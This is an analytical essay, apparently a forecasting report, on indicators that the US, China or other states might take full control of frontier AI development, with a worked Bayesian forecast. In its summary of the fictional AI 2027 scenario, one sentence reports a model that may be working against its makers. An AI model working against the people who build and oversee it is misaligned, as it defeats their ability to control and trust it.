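Kupor's interview makes the last row the most likely, so a report limited to audits should change a reader's view little. A request for new powers would be more informative because the charter apparently doesn't require one. The finding about weights would also matter, even if mildly worded. Aschenbrenner and Gladstone AI both base much of their case on Chinese espionage, and Clayton, as head of the intelligence agencies, is the official best placed to say whether they are right.

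The Force could also put its most important findings in a classified annex or miss its deadline. Neither would be a strong sign, since intelligence officials classify many things and federal task forces are often late.

A recommendation for a project would still need money. The president's budget request for the next fiscal year is also due by law on February 1, 2027, the first Monday of the month, although presidents often send it late. If the Force recommended a frontier training program and the budget included no funds for it, the recommendation would remain only a call for a project. If the budget did request the money, the new Democratic majorities in Congress would have to decide whether to give this president his own frontier AI program.

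## How the signs differ in China and other states

In June 2026, officials in both Washington and Beijing were interested in owning part of a leading AI developer. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* (2026) compared the Trump administration's reported talks with OpenAI and other laboratories to a Chinese state fund's plan to invest in DeepSeek. A stake would give the US government a new way to influence a developer. The Chinese government already has several other ways to do so, so buying a stake is weaker evidence of its plans.

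### What the Chinese state can already do

Chinese companies with at least three Communist Party members are supposed to have a party organization. State bodies hold special management shares in some technology companies, usually about 1% of the company. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got to name one of its three directors. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have generally had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities.

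The Chinese state also has its own computing. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a national network that pools public and private data centers, an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups, and state-backed laboratories in several cities. According to The Cairo Review, the current five-year plan includes national monitoring and dispatch of computing, which could eventually let officials decide whose work runs in a data center the state doesn't own.

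Officials can also use administrative guidance, telling executives what they want without issuing a formal order. In the summer of 2026, the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). No limits followed immediately, but the companies learned of the ministry's concerns.

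Several events that would be unusual in the United States are therefore ordinary in China:

| Event | In the United States | In China |
|---|---|---|
| A state body buys 1% of a developer, with a board seat | Moderate sign | Very weak |
| Officials ask developers to limit access to a model | Moderate | Weak |
| Developers must register models | Weak to moderate | Very weak |
| Officials give one developer most of the scarce chips | Strong | Strong |
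| The state formally seizes a developer | Close to decisive for that company | Adds little control, but shows that milder tools failed |

Formal seizure is a poor sign to watch for in China because the state could take control of a developer's work long before taking its shares, or without ever taking them.

### Steering before seizure

The Cairo Review argues that "state steering" describes China better than nationalization does. The government needs skilled engineers, commercial customers and competing companies to stay near the frontier, and a takeover could damage all of these. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private firms in the economy. The Review therefore expects Beijing to surround developers with state computing, procurement and standards while leaving them formally independent. It lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures:

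1. One developer becomes indispensable and resists state guidance.
2. A model contributes to a serious cyber, biological or political incident.
3. China faces a war or an acute crisis, for example over Taiwan.
4. American or allied developers cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms whose incentives don't match the state's.
5. The state loses control over computing, perhaps because developers rely on foreign data centers or foreign capital.

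Even then, the Review expects tighter licensing, compulsory government access and controlled allocation of computing to come before expropriation.

Many American analysts disagree and see Chinese developers as "already nationalized in all but name", as the Review puts it, because a company that can't refuse the state is private only in a formal sense. The objection is serious because the definition of full state control also ignores ownership. It can be tested by looking at who has actually made the decisions at particular companies.

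The most useful case is DeepSeek, which raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June 2026 in its first outside funding round. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* reports that the state's National AI Industry Investment Fund received votes and can sell at any time, while commercial investors such as Tencent received no votes and can't sell for five years. These terms come from a press report that Reuters could not independently verify, according to stol.it's *DeepSeek sammelt bei erster Finanzierungsrunde Milliarden ein*.

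CIW concludes that anyone doing business with DeepSeek is in effect dealing with its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Beijing. The size of their stakes suggests that Liang has most of the control. He holds about 84% of the company. The fund contributed about 1 billion yuan, which buys roughly a quarter of 1% at the reported valuation of $52 billion to $59 billion. Unless the fund has undisclosed vetoes, it can't overrule him, and it is free to sell its stake like an ordinary investor.

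Liang also seems to choose the company's goals. He repeatedly told investors in May that he remained committed to AGI (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*), whereas RAND found that Chinese leaders were more interested in industrial uses of AI than in a race to AGI. If the state had nationalized the company in all but name, their priorities would probably be closer.

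Powerful state-backed institutions joined a further DeepSeek funding round of nearly $16 billion in October, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The terms of their investment would matter more than the amount, as they would if the U.S. government took a stake in an American developer.

The state has more influence over which chips DeepSeek uses. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged the company to use Huawei's processors, and that the company went back to Nvidia's for training after technical problems. If that is right, officials influenced how DeepSeek trained its model but did not insist on Huawei's processors when they worked badly.

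Manus, an AI agent start-up founded in China that had moved to Singapore, is a better case for the skeptics. In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of the company. The order showed that the state could decide who may own a Chinese-founded developer even after the developer had moved abroad. The Straits Times also reports that China has extended travel curbs to top AI staff at private companies, which gives the state some control over people. But both measures are prohibitions that keep technology and researchers from leaving, and neither determines what developers build.

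### The export rules of October 2026

On October 16 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporting the weights or unpublished core technology of a large model would require a license if the model met any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 computing operations.
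- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

No released Chinese model was thought to have met the first condition, since the largest training runs took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Four models met the second condition, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The third is so broad that officials could apply it to almost any prominent model.

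Registration before export became compulsory immediately, but the licensing rules were still a draft in mid-November, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The law firm notes that a proposed ban would also cover models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law. Exporting such a model could be illegal even if the data never left China.

The ministry promised near-automatic licenses for open-source releases. Its licensing rules also didn't cover remote access, so a foreign customer could keep using a covered model on its developer's servers. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. That account came from state media, which had an interest in reassuring the industry, but the releases are easy to check.

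The rules fit the Cairo Review's argument well. The state created a way to restrict companies and required them to identify themselves, but let them proceed. The ministry also promised easy licensing for computing centers that Chinese companies build and run abroad, which suggests that officials do not yet see foreign data centers as a loss of control, the Review's fifth condition.

The events of 2025 and 2026 don't show the Chinese state running the developers, though the skeptics are right about what it could do. A reasonable record of DeepSeek's decision rights would list "company decides" for training and "state can forbid" for release and for transfers of weights abroad.

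A Chinese version of the forecast statement should add a rule that the state counts as holding a right only after officials have used it to give an order. Otherwise, someone could claim that the statement is already true, because officials could probably order any developer to train a model or hand over its weights.

### Signs that would be informative in China

The most informative sign would be a decision to concentrate scarce chips on one developer. China's largest known training runs used about a twenty-fifth of the computing that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, so if the government wanted a frontier project, it would probably have to take computing away from other companies. If one developer trained a model with 10^26 operations while its rivals postponed their own large training runs, concentration would be a likely explanation. If all the developers' training runs grew together, larger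 imports or better domestic chips would explain the growth just as well. Officials might also concentrate chips merely to avoid waste, as RAND criticizes China for allocating them inefficiently. The sign would be stronger if officials also told the favored developer what to train.

The next sign would be a merger of developers on official instructions. Two struggling start-ups might merge for commercial reasons, so the evidence of state direction would be an order, a state-appointed chief executive or a decision to cancel one company's training runs. Z.ai and MiniMax have been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, so a merger involving either would leave a public record. DeepSeek is private and could be reorganized with much less disclosure.

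The transfer of a leading team to a state laboratory would also be a useful sign, because researchers now move mainly between private employers. CIW reports that DeepSeek lost researchers to ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi, and that it raised money largely to keep the rest. One researcher who joins a state laboratory may have personal reasons. If 50 moved there from DeepSeek in the same month, with their project and its computing, the state would have acquired most of a developer without taking any of its shares.

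An end to open release is harder to interpret. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that the government could have stopped the open releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 but did not. Open models attract foreign users to Chinese technology and put pressure on American companies' high prices. Open release also suits developers that lack the chips to serve many customers themselves.

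Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change the policy. The best models need expensive hardware, and anyone who used one to organize opposition would still have to reach people through closely monitored platforms. He thinks a growing risk of cyberattacks on Chinese targets is a more plausible reason for a clampdown. Legal experts at a roundtable in May suggested possible restrictions under which developers would register basic open-source tools, submit more advanced ones to security reviews, and keep the most sensitive frontier models within China or unreleased.

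Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* recommends watching for closed releases from laboratories that used to publish their best models. One such release would be weak evidence of state pressure. Alibaba kept its leading model closed in the spring of 2026, apparently for business reasons, while DeepSeek and Moonshot continued to publish theirs. It would be much stronger evidence if several developers closed their models within weeks of an official meeting.

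As long as China's leading developers keep publishing the weights of their best models, full state control of those models is very unlikely, because nobody can have the final say over who runs a model that anyone can download. Even a complete ban on open release would be less informative, since it would show only that the state can forbid developers to publish weights.

### The Emirates, Britain and the European Union

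In the United Arab Emirates, public ownership is where AI development began, so it can't serve as a warning. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, trained the Falcon models and published their weights. The state had the final say over those models from the start, but they were not at the frontier. Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and learned from about 3.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

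6 × 180 billion × 3.5 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 operations

GPT-4, released the same year, took about 2 × 10^25, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. That is about five times as much.

The Emirates have since put much of their money into foreign companies' frontier models. MGX, a state-backed fund, bought shares in OpenAI and xAI. In May 2025 the Abu Dhabi company G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, agreed to build a one-gigawatt computing cluster that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. An Emirati body would own the site, but OpenAI would keep its weights, and the US government could stop the supply of chips, which needed American export licenses. An agreement that gave the Emirates a copy of a frontier model's weights and the right to continue training the model would be a much stronger sign of state control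 than a larger data center.

British and European public computing mostly supports research and industry. The same method used for the American laboratories' machines gives these rough figures:

| Machine | AI processors | Operations in 90 days | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | About 1.7 × 10^25 | Shared research |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | About 7 × 10^25 | Shared research, some industry |
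| One planned EU "gigafactory" | About 100,000 | About 7 × 10^26 with Blackwell chips | Large models for companies and researchers |

Britain announced in January 2025 that it would expand its public AI computing at least twentyfold by 2030. Twenty machines the size of Isambard-AI, all working on one model, could perform about 3.4 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, which is fewer than the estimated number used to train Grok 4. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but doesn't train them. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the American company Alphabet owns it, so a British attempt to take control of it would immediately cause a dispute with the United States.

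The EU's plan is more ambitious. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for several gigafactories, whose purposes include training very large models. Companies and public bodies would share the costs, and a company that trained a model there would normally keep the weights. The program would therefore help European developers compete without giving the EU the final say over them. The Commission's power under the EU's AI Act is again a power to forbid, since it can restrict a general-purpose model or withdraw it from the European market.

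No European government seems likely to pay for a frontier project alone. Belfield estimates that frontier training by 2030 could require tens of millions of chips and hundreds of billions of dollars. He proposes that the United States, its allies and companies work together on one project, which would start with a pilot and later absorb the remaining frontier efforts. For Britain or the EU, a funded agreement to join such a pilot would be a better sign than a new supercomputer. The agreement would need to specify whether the allies had a say in training or only access to the results.

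### How one state's steps affect another's

In 2020, China added algorithms to its export-control list after Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its American business was sold, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The October 2026 proposal also has an American precedent, since its threshold of 10^26 operations is the one President Biden used in 2023. ChinaTalk notes that the ministry said it had consulted international practice.

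Fear of a rival's models can have the same effect. Chinese officials worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese networks, and the founder of a leading Chinese cybersecurity company said China needed its own Mythos. But not every Chinese step has been a reply to an American one. China blocked the Manus sale in April and tightened its rules on overseas deals in early June, before the United States put export controls on Anthropic's models.

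American controls can also encourage China to keep its models open. The Cairo Review suggests that foreign customers will find Chinese open models more attractive if Washington can suddenly cut off access to American ones. Beijing would then have a commercial reason to keep its models available, even while it treated the American controls as a security threat.

Each government may mistake the other's partial control over AI developers for preparation to seize them. According to the Review, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the presence of Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency, as proof that the US government would put its security demands above a company's values. But Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, which a company under full state control could hardly do.

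Americans can make the opposite mistake by interpreting a party organization or a 1% state holding in a Chinese company as they would in an American one. The Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in the military. However, in January 2025 the US government restricted exports to Zhipu, now called Z.ai, for allegedly helping China's military modernize. Even if the allegation is correct, military work doesn't show who controls a company's training runs, and American developers also supply their armed forces.

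A government can act on a mistaken reading of another country's decision. If China ended open releases because it feared hacking, American officials might wrongly conclude that it was hiding a national AGI project and ask for more power over American developers. The estimated probability of full state control in the United States should therefore rise slightly, and rise further only if American officials acted on that belief.

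## Which moves would come last before full control

The US government's last moves before full state control would probably be an order directing computing power to a state project, state custody of model weights, rules about who may work on the models, and a ban on training models outside that project. Buying or seizing a company is less likely to come last. Some of the last moves could happen within days, so an observer needs to know what has to be in place before each one.

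### Two accounts of the sequence

The Cairo Review expects American control to grow in three stages:

1. Visibility. Officials require reports, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters.
2. Conditional permission. Officials decide who may use certain models and whether companies may release weights, and they get a say over dangerous hacking and biology capabilities.
3. Operational integration. Companies develop some models in classified programs and secure facilities. The government directs part of their capacity and gives them priority for chips and power.

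The Review also names four triggers that could push Washington into the third stage or beyond. A model might cross a widely recognized threshold, for example in hacking or automated research, especially if its developer admits that general release is unsafe. Officials might learn of a major training run too late, or find that they can't evaluate a model themselves. The military might come to depend on frontier models and demand the right to override a company's limits. A shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough, might seem to threaten the American lead.

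Two of these triggers had partly occurred by the end of 2026. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release, and the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" terms. Both events increased the government's involvement with the developers, but neither led to a takeover. Another trigger of similar scale should therefore only moderately raise the estimated probability of full state control.

AI 2027, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, describes a similar sequence at a leading developer called OpenBrain. In February 2027, the president receives a memo with options up to full nationalization. His advisers warn that a takeover could destroy what makes the company valuable, so he only adds security requirements to its military contract. China then steals the model's weights, and the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to the company's security team. In May, everyone who works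 on the models is given two months under the contract to get a security clearance. By August, officials have a contingency plan to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to give rival companies' data centers to OpenBrain.

In the AI 2027 scenario, a memo leaked in October reveals that the newest model may be working against its makers. The government responds by putting officials on a joint committee that oversees the company. In one of the scenario's two endings, the president carries out the DPA plan in November. He shuts down the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.

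| Stage | Matching events in the fictional scenario | US record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The company briefs officials on an unreleased model | Voluntary testing; no federal duty to report training runs |
| Conditional permission | Almost none | Export controls in June, lifted after 18 days; officials involved in choosing early users |
| Operational integration | Security staff, clearances, joint committee, transfer of computing | Anthropic engineers at the National Security Agency; eight companies' products in classified Pentagon systems |

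The scenario nearly skips the middle stage because its officials mainly fear theft and defeat by China. Real officials in 2026 worried more about what users might do with a released model, and they intervened most in the middle stage. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If theft becomes the main fear, the scenario's order becomes more plausible.

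Even the scenario's ending might not count as full state control. Its final committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, and the whole committee must approve changes to the rules that govern the AI's behavior. If executives can still block an important decision, the state does not have the final say. The scenario is only one imagined path, and its writers say they are "not particularly attached" to it.

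### Four routes

| Route | Early moves | Late moves | Reversal becomes hard once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual absorption | Early access to models, security help, clearances | Custody of weights, orders about training | The company can't train a model without government sites and cleared staff |
| Seizure or direction in a crisis | Declared emergency, threats, an order to one company | Officials direct training and release at several companies | Officials have their own copy of the weights |
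| Public project | Training mandate, director, first appropriation | Reserved private computing, transfer of company teams | The project's model leads and the core staff have moved |
| Bar on private training | Reports on large runs, a finding that chips are scarce | Computing goes to a state project, with limits on everyone else | Companies have missed a generation of models |

A government could begin to absorb an AI company gradually by offering services the company wants. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Trump's June memorandum on national security directed agencies to form deeper partnerships with AI companies and to guard frontier models and data centers against foreign adversaries. A developer worried about Chinese hackers might welcome that protection. The agency providing it might then ask to vet employees, and later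 to move the most sensitive work to a secure site. Each request would have a sensible justification, and none would necessarily require a new law.

The company would keep its decision rights until officials could order training or hold the weights against its wishes. Barnett and Scher suggest that a partnership might become a fully nationalized project because the government's aim could change from only preserving the American lead to gaining a decisive advantage over every rival. Outsiders might not learn of such a change. They already can't see the release framework that the administration finished in August, and Conner notes that it is unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

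Absorption becomes hard to reverse when a company that left would lose its ability to work as well as its contract. If a developer's latest model existed only on a classified site, in code that only cleared employees could read, the developer might be legally free to leave but unable to take anything useful with it.

A seizure would start with an incident or a refusal. The president would declare an emergency and give orders to one company, which would comply or sue. Officials would then take charge of its training and releases. For full state control, they would have to do the same at other leading companies or build a dominant federal project around the first one. The government returned the railroads to their owners in 1920, and it could do the same with an AI company. But custody of the weights is harder to undo than control of the company's offices, because a court that ordered officials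 to delete the weights would have trouble confirming that they had deleted every copy.

A public project is easy to stop early, because Congress can refuse to fund it. Barnett and Scher list incentives the government could offer companies to join, including money, computing, data, help with security and less bureaucracy. Patriotism might persuade some companies, and the government could legally require the rest to join. Once the best researchers had moved to the project and its model was ahead, canceling the project would not quickly restore the private companies. Their former employees might return, but the companies would have to rebuild their training programs with older models.

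### A monopoly on computing

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains how the government could stop private frontier training without buying any company. The argument has four steps:

1. The government starts its own AGI project and declares it necessary for national defense.
2. It uses the DPA to make companies accept contracts for the computing that the project needs.
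3. It controls the distribution of the remaining supply, so that nobody else can assemble enough for a frontier training run.
4. Private developers still exist and can sell their old models, but only the state can train new ones at the frontier.

Hastings-Woodhouse says the act, read literally, appears to allow this, but that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. That caution is justified, because presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. The finding comes from research by James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, which the Institute for Law & AI cites in a commentary on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Baker described the power's broad wording as the sort that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". A judge might not let such wording support a takeover of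 a whole industry.

The third step is also harder than it looks, because taking most of the chips would not stop private training. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, a frontier model at the end of 2027 would take about 1.4 × 10^28 operations. Berg and Ho estimated that all the AI chips American companies were likely to own by around then could perform about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. One private training run would therefore need this share of the chips:

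1.4 × 10^28 ÷ 3 × 10^29 ≈ 5%

If the government took 80% of the chips, the remaining 20% could in principle support four such runs at once. Companies would need many of those chips to serve customers, but a determined developer could cut back its services to free them up. For a complete monopoly, the government would therefore also have to limit how companies used the chips they kept, and use inspectors to enforce the limits. The fictional president in AI 2027 does something similar when he closes the rivals' projects as well as selling their computing power.

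A government might gain full control of frontier AI development without a complete monopoly or a formal ban on private training, if its own project's models took the lead. A project with 80% of the chips could use 16 times as much computing power on one model as a company with 5%. Private training would continue but would probably fall behind the frontier.

Congress could instead forbid private training directly. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until there is a federal agency to protect the public from AI risks. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also describes a clause in the FRONTIER Act that would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent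 catastrophic risk". That clause makes the Act a stronger sign of state control than it would be with only its disclosure rules.

A ban on frontier AI development leads to a state monopoly only if it exempts a government project, or if officials can grant permits to that project and refuse everyone else. If the ban also stops government laboratories, it does not give the state control. An exemption in such a bill therefore matters more than the length of the pause.

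### How much notice each late move would give

The same late moves appear in several routes. These notice times are rough estimates, based on the events of 2026 and on earlier takeovers:

| Late move | Routes | Likely public notice | What outsiders might see first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocating computing to a state project | All four | Days to weeks before the order | Talk of a chip shortage, canceled deliveries, company filings |
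| Compulsory custody of weights | Absorption, seizure, public project | None to a few days | A new secure site, a lawsuit, changed contract terms |
| Orders to staff | Absorption, seizure, public project | One to three months, or days in a seizure | Clearance deadlines, foreign researchers losing access |
| Ban on private training | Seizure, public project, bar on training | One to three months for a crisis law, hours for an emergency order | A bill with an exemption for the state, an agency letter |

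Taking custody of the weights gives the least notice because copying a model is quick. AI 2027 describes a scenario in which Chinese spies steal a model of about three terabytes in under two hours while trying to avoid detection. Officials with the company's passwords would not need to hide what they were doing. If the company had agreed to the transfer in a classified contract, the public might hear nothing about it.

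An allocation order gives more notice because it affects chipmakers, cloud companies and their customers, and several of them would have to tell investors. A developer that lost new deliveries could keep using the chips it already had, so months might pass before its frontier training ended. An order that took over existing data centers would work much faster and should raise the estimate more.

Orders to staff are hard to keep secret because hundreds of people would receive them. Officials could decide who may work on a model, but the Defense Production Act would not let them stop anyone from resigning. A sudden rule that excluded foreign researchers would probably reach reporters within days, as the export controls did in June.

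The government can act much faster against one company. ExoBrain (2026) reported that Hegseth's February ultimatum to Anthropic ran for only three days, until close of business on the third.

By definition, full state control must last at least 90 days, so it would have to begin by October 3, 2030, to count by the deadline. An observer who missed every earlier sign could still notice a takeover during those 90 days, unless the government kept it secret.

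### Why the order isn't fixed

The events of 2026 did not follow the three stages in order. Anthropic's engineers were working inside the National Security Agency, a form of operational integration, while no federal law required the company to report its training runs. The Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic in February, months before the White House created its voluntary testing program. The June export controls came ten days after an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

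The government can also loosen its control, as it did when Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement and when the Commerce Department lifted its export controls. According to the Cairo Review, disputes like the one over those controls will create pressure for new powers, because each one shows that there is no settled way to decide them. The prediction of pressure seems right, but by early December Congress had not passed a law to relieve it.

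In November, officials may have considered one of the strongest late moves for reasons unrelated to AGI. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 during a scandal, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Lau and colleagues report that Trump had lobbied the directors himself. The Washington Post then reported that Hegseth and his deputy had discussed using the DPA to pressure the board. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law* explains that the idea was to push more of Nvidia's production into military projects, which would have reduced its sales to other customers.

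The Daily Beast's *Leak Reveals Pentagon Pete's Wild Plan to Reinstate Sex-Mad CEO* reports that the Pentagon denied the discussions took place. It also cites Bill Greenwalt, a Defense Production Act expert at the American Enterprise Institute, who said the law did not support such a use. No order followed, so the episode is weak evidence about state control of AI. But if the report is accurate, officials considered diverting the main supply of AI chips, and the public learned of it only after the dispute was over.

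Even when a crisis disrupts the political order, the government can't enforce a ban on large training runs unless it knows where the chips are. Cloud companies could tell it. The Cairo Review reports that Amazon Web Services apparently alerted officials to the weakness in Anthropic's safeguards in June, and suggests that cloud providers may come to act almost as regulators. If the main cloud companies agreed to give officials continuous information about private training runs, the government could make several late moves at short notice.

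### The forces against a takeover

AI companies are expensive to buy, which pushes the government toward cheaper forms of control. The Cairo Review adds that a takeover would raise questions about liability, intellectual property and antitrust law, because the developers have so many contracts for computing, energy and products. Taking custody of weights or directing chips would avoid some of these questions.

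Staff can resist a seizure or a forced transfer by leaving. In AI 2027, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but gives up after intense employee protests. Axios reported in late November that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Those employees might support a ban on training but refuse to build a military model. Employees would have less leverage if AI systems did more of the research. In AI 2027, clearance rules force some people out, but this does only moderate harm to the project because it is heavily automated.

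Litigation pushes officials toward existing laws, informal requests and contracts that companies sign voluntarily. It does little to protect a company that depends on the same officials for its next release and decides not to sue.

The November elections make a public project less likely while Trump is president. From January 3, 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, so they can refuse to fund a federal AGI project and block any bill that gives Trump new powers to seize companies. They have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry. Wiblin suggests in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats make company staff testify under oath about which models the companies are training and how much computing they use. Such hearings could give the public more notice of a gradual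 absorption.

Democrats can't easily take away powers the president already has. A bill normally needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member votes. Even if every Democrat agreed, they would need four Republican senators to pass a bill, and 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a Trump veto. Both sides therefore have reason to use measures that avoid an ordinary vote. Trump could rely on old laws, which give less warning than new ones. Democrats could attach conditions to spending bills, or to the renewal of the DPA's temporary powers if the current Congress extends them only into early 2027.

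The same majorities increase the chance of laws that let officials forbid releases or training. Trump's veto makes such laws less likely, and his adviser David Sacks has dismissed Amodei's proposals as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Wiblin guesses that overcoming the veto would take an incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face hack. After something worse, he expects the public might welcome interference with AI companies instead of wanting it kept to a minimum. That would make a ban on private training much more likely, but it would not by itself lead Congress to build a state project.

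The elections are a weaker obstacle after January 2029, because a new president whose party controlled Congress could get money and legal powers that Trump probably can't.

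## How to weigh the signs together

Someone who follows every kind of sign will soon have a long list of events, most of which fit several explanations of what the government is doing. To turn the list into a probability, they have to compare how well each explanation accounts for each event, without counting the same news twice.

### Four explanations for each event

A coming takeover is one explanation for a new stake, order or restriction. Three others would leave the companies with the final say:

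- Regulation: officials want to stop dangerous models and leave the rest to the companies.
- Industrial policy: officials want more chips, factories and research in the United States.
- Political bargaining: the administration wants money, loyalty or better contract terms, and the companies want goodwill.

A government can do all of these at once, so the four explanations need definitions that allow exactly one to be true. "Takeover" means that the government takes full control by the deadline in the forecast statement. The other three each mean that it doesn't, and that its main purpose is the one named. The four probabilities must therefore add up to 100%.

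In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) describes a method he developed for comparing rival explanations. Analysts draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, then take one piece of evidence at a time and mark how well it fits each explanation. Evidence that fits all of them equally well doesn't help analysts choose, however dramatic it is. For example, a doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but not what the illness is.

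The chapter uses invented evidence to assess whether Iraq would retaliate after the US bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statements get no weight, because he might have said the same thing whatever he planned. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are strong evidence, because Iraq would be more likely to make them if it were planning to retaliate. By the same reasoning, a president's remarks about nationalizing AI companies deserve much less weight than an order to a chip supplier.

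Analysts can also fill in the table with numbers, by asking how probable the evidence would be if each explanation were true. Every number in this example is illustrative:

| | Takeover | Regulation | Industrial policy | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 4% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Chance of a non-voting government stake in a frontier developer | 48% | 10% | 35% | 75% |
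| Chance of an order allocating computing capacity to government AI work | 30% | 2% | 10% | 3% |

A regulator has little use for shares, but a company that wants favors might offer the government shares, as OpenAI did. An allocation order would be unusual under any of the explanations, but it would be least surprising if a takeover were coming.

The likelihood ratio of a sign is its probability if full state control is coming, divided by its probability if it isn't. The three rival explanations start out equally probable here, so the second probability is the simple average of the sign's probabilities under each of them. The stake has a probability of 48% if full state control is coming and an average of 40% under the rivals, so its ratio is 48 ÷ 40 = 1.2. For the order, the probabilities are 30% and 5%, so the ratio is 30 ÷ 5 = 6. A ratio above 1 raises the estimated probability of full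 state control, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

### Does the method improve judgment?

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, tested the version without numbers on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half had just completed training in the method and had to use it, while the others worked however they liked. All 50 judged which of four tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew how large each tribe was and how common 12 traits were in it, such as having a job or speaking a particular language. From those figures, the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities and compare them with the analysts' judgments.

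The trained analysts missed the right probabilities by 26 percentage points on average and the untrained ones by 21, a difference that could be due to chance. Random guesses would have missed by 33. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 177% in the trained group and 154% in the untrained group. The trained group was much better at judging which traits were useful evidence, but this didn't make its probabilities more accurate. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the traits' real usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the untrained group.

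Part of the trouble may be that analysts using the standard version score each explanation only by the evidence against it. Suppose one explanation fits four pieces of evidence very well and conflicts badly with a fifth, while another fits almost nothing and conflicts mildly with one piece. The method ranks the second higher. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) also point out that the method can depart from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, when some explanations start out much more likely than others. That applies here, because a takeover starts at 4% and the alternatives together at 96%.

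Simple arithmetic helped far more than the training. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error fell by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%, and groups of two or three got most of the benefit of averaging. Averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount, so much of the benefit came from extreme answers canceling out. But the analysts' averaged answers also ranked the tribes better as the groups grew, unlike averages of random answers.

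A forecaster can therefore use Heuer's table to find the useful evidence, then calculate how much that evidence should change the estimate. The forecaster can also ask two other people for their own estimates before any discussion and average the three. These steps don't correct inaccurate inputs. The analysts in the experiment had exact frequencies for every trait, and nobody has those for government takeovers of AI development.

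### A worked forecast

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A starting probability of 4% gives odds of 4 ÷ 96, or about 0.042. Each sign multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. The updated probability is the resulting odds divided by one plus those odds.

After the non-voting stake:

0.0417 × 1.2 = 0.05, and 0.05 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 5%

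After the allocation order:

0.05 × 6 = 0.30, and 0.30 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 23%

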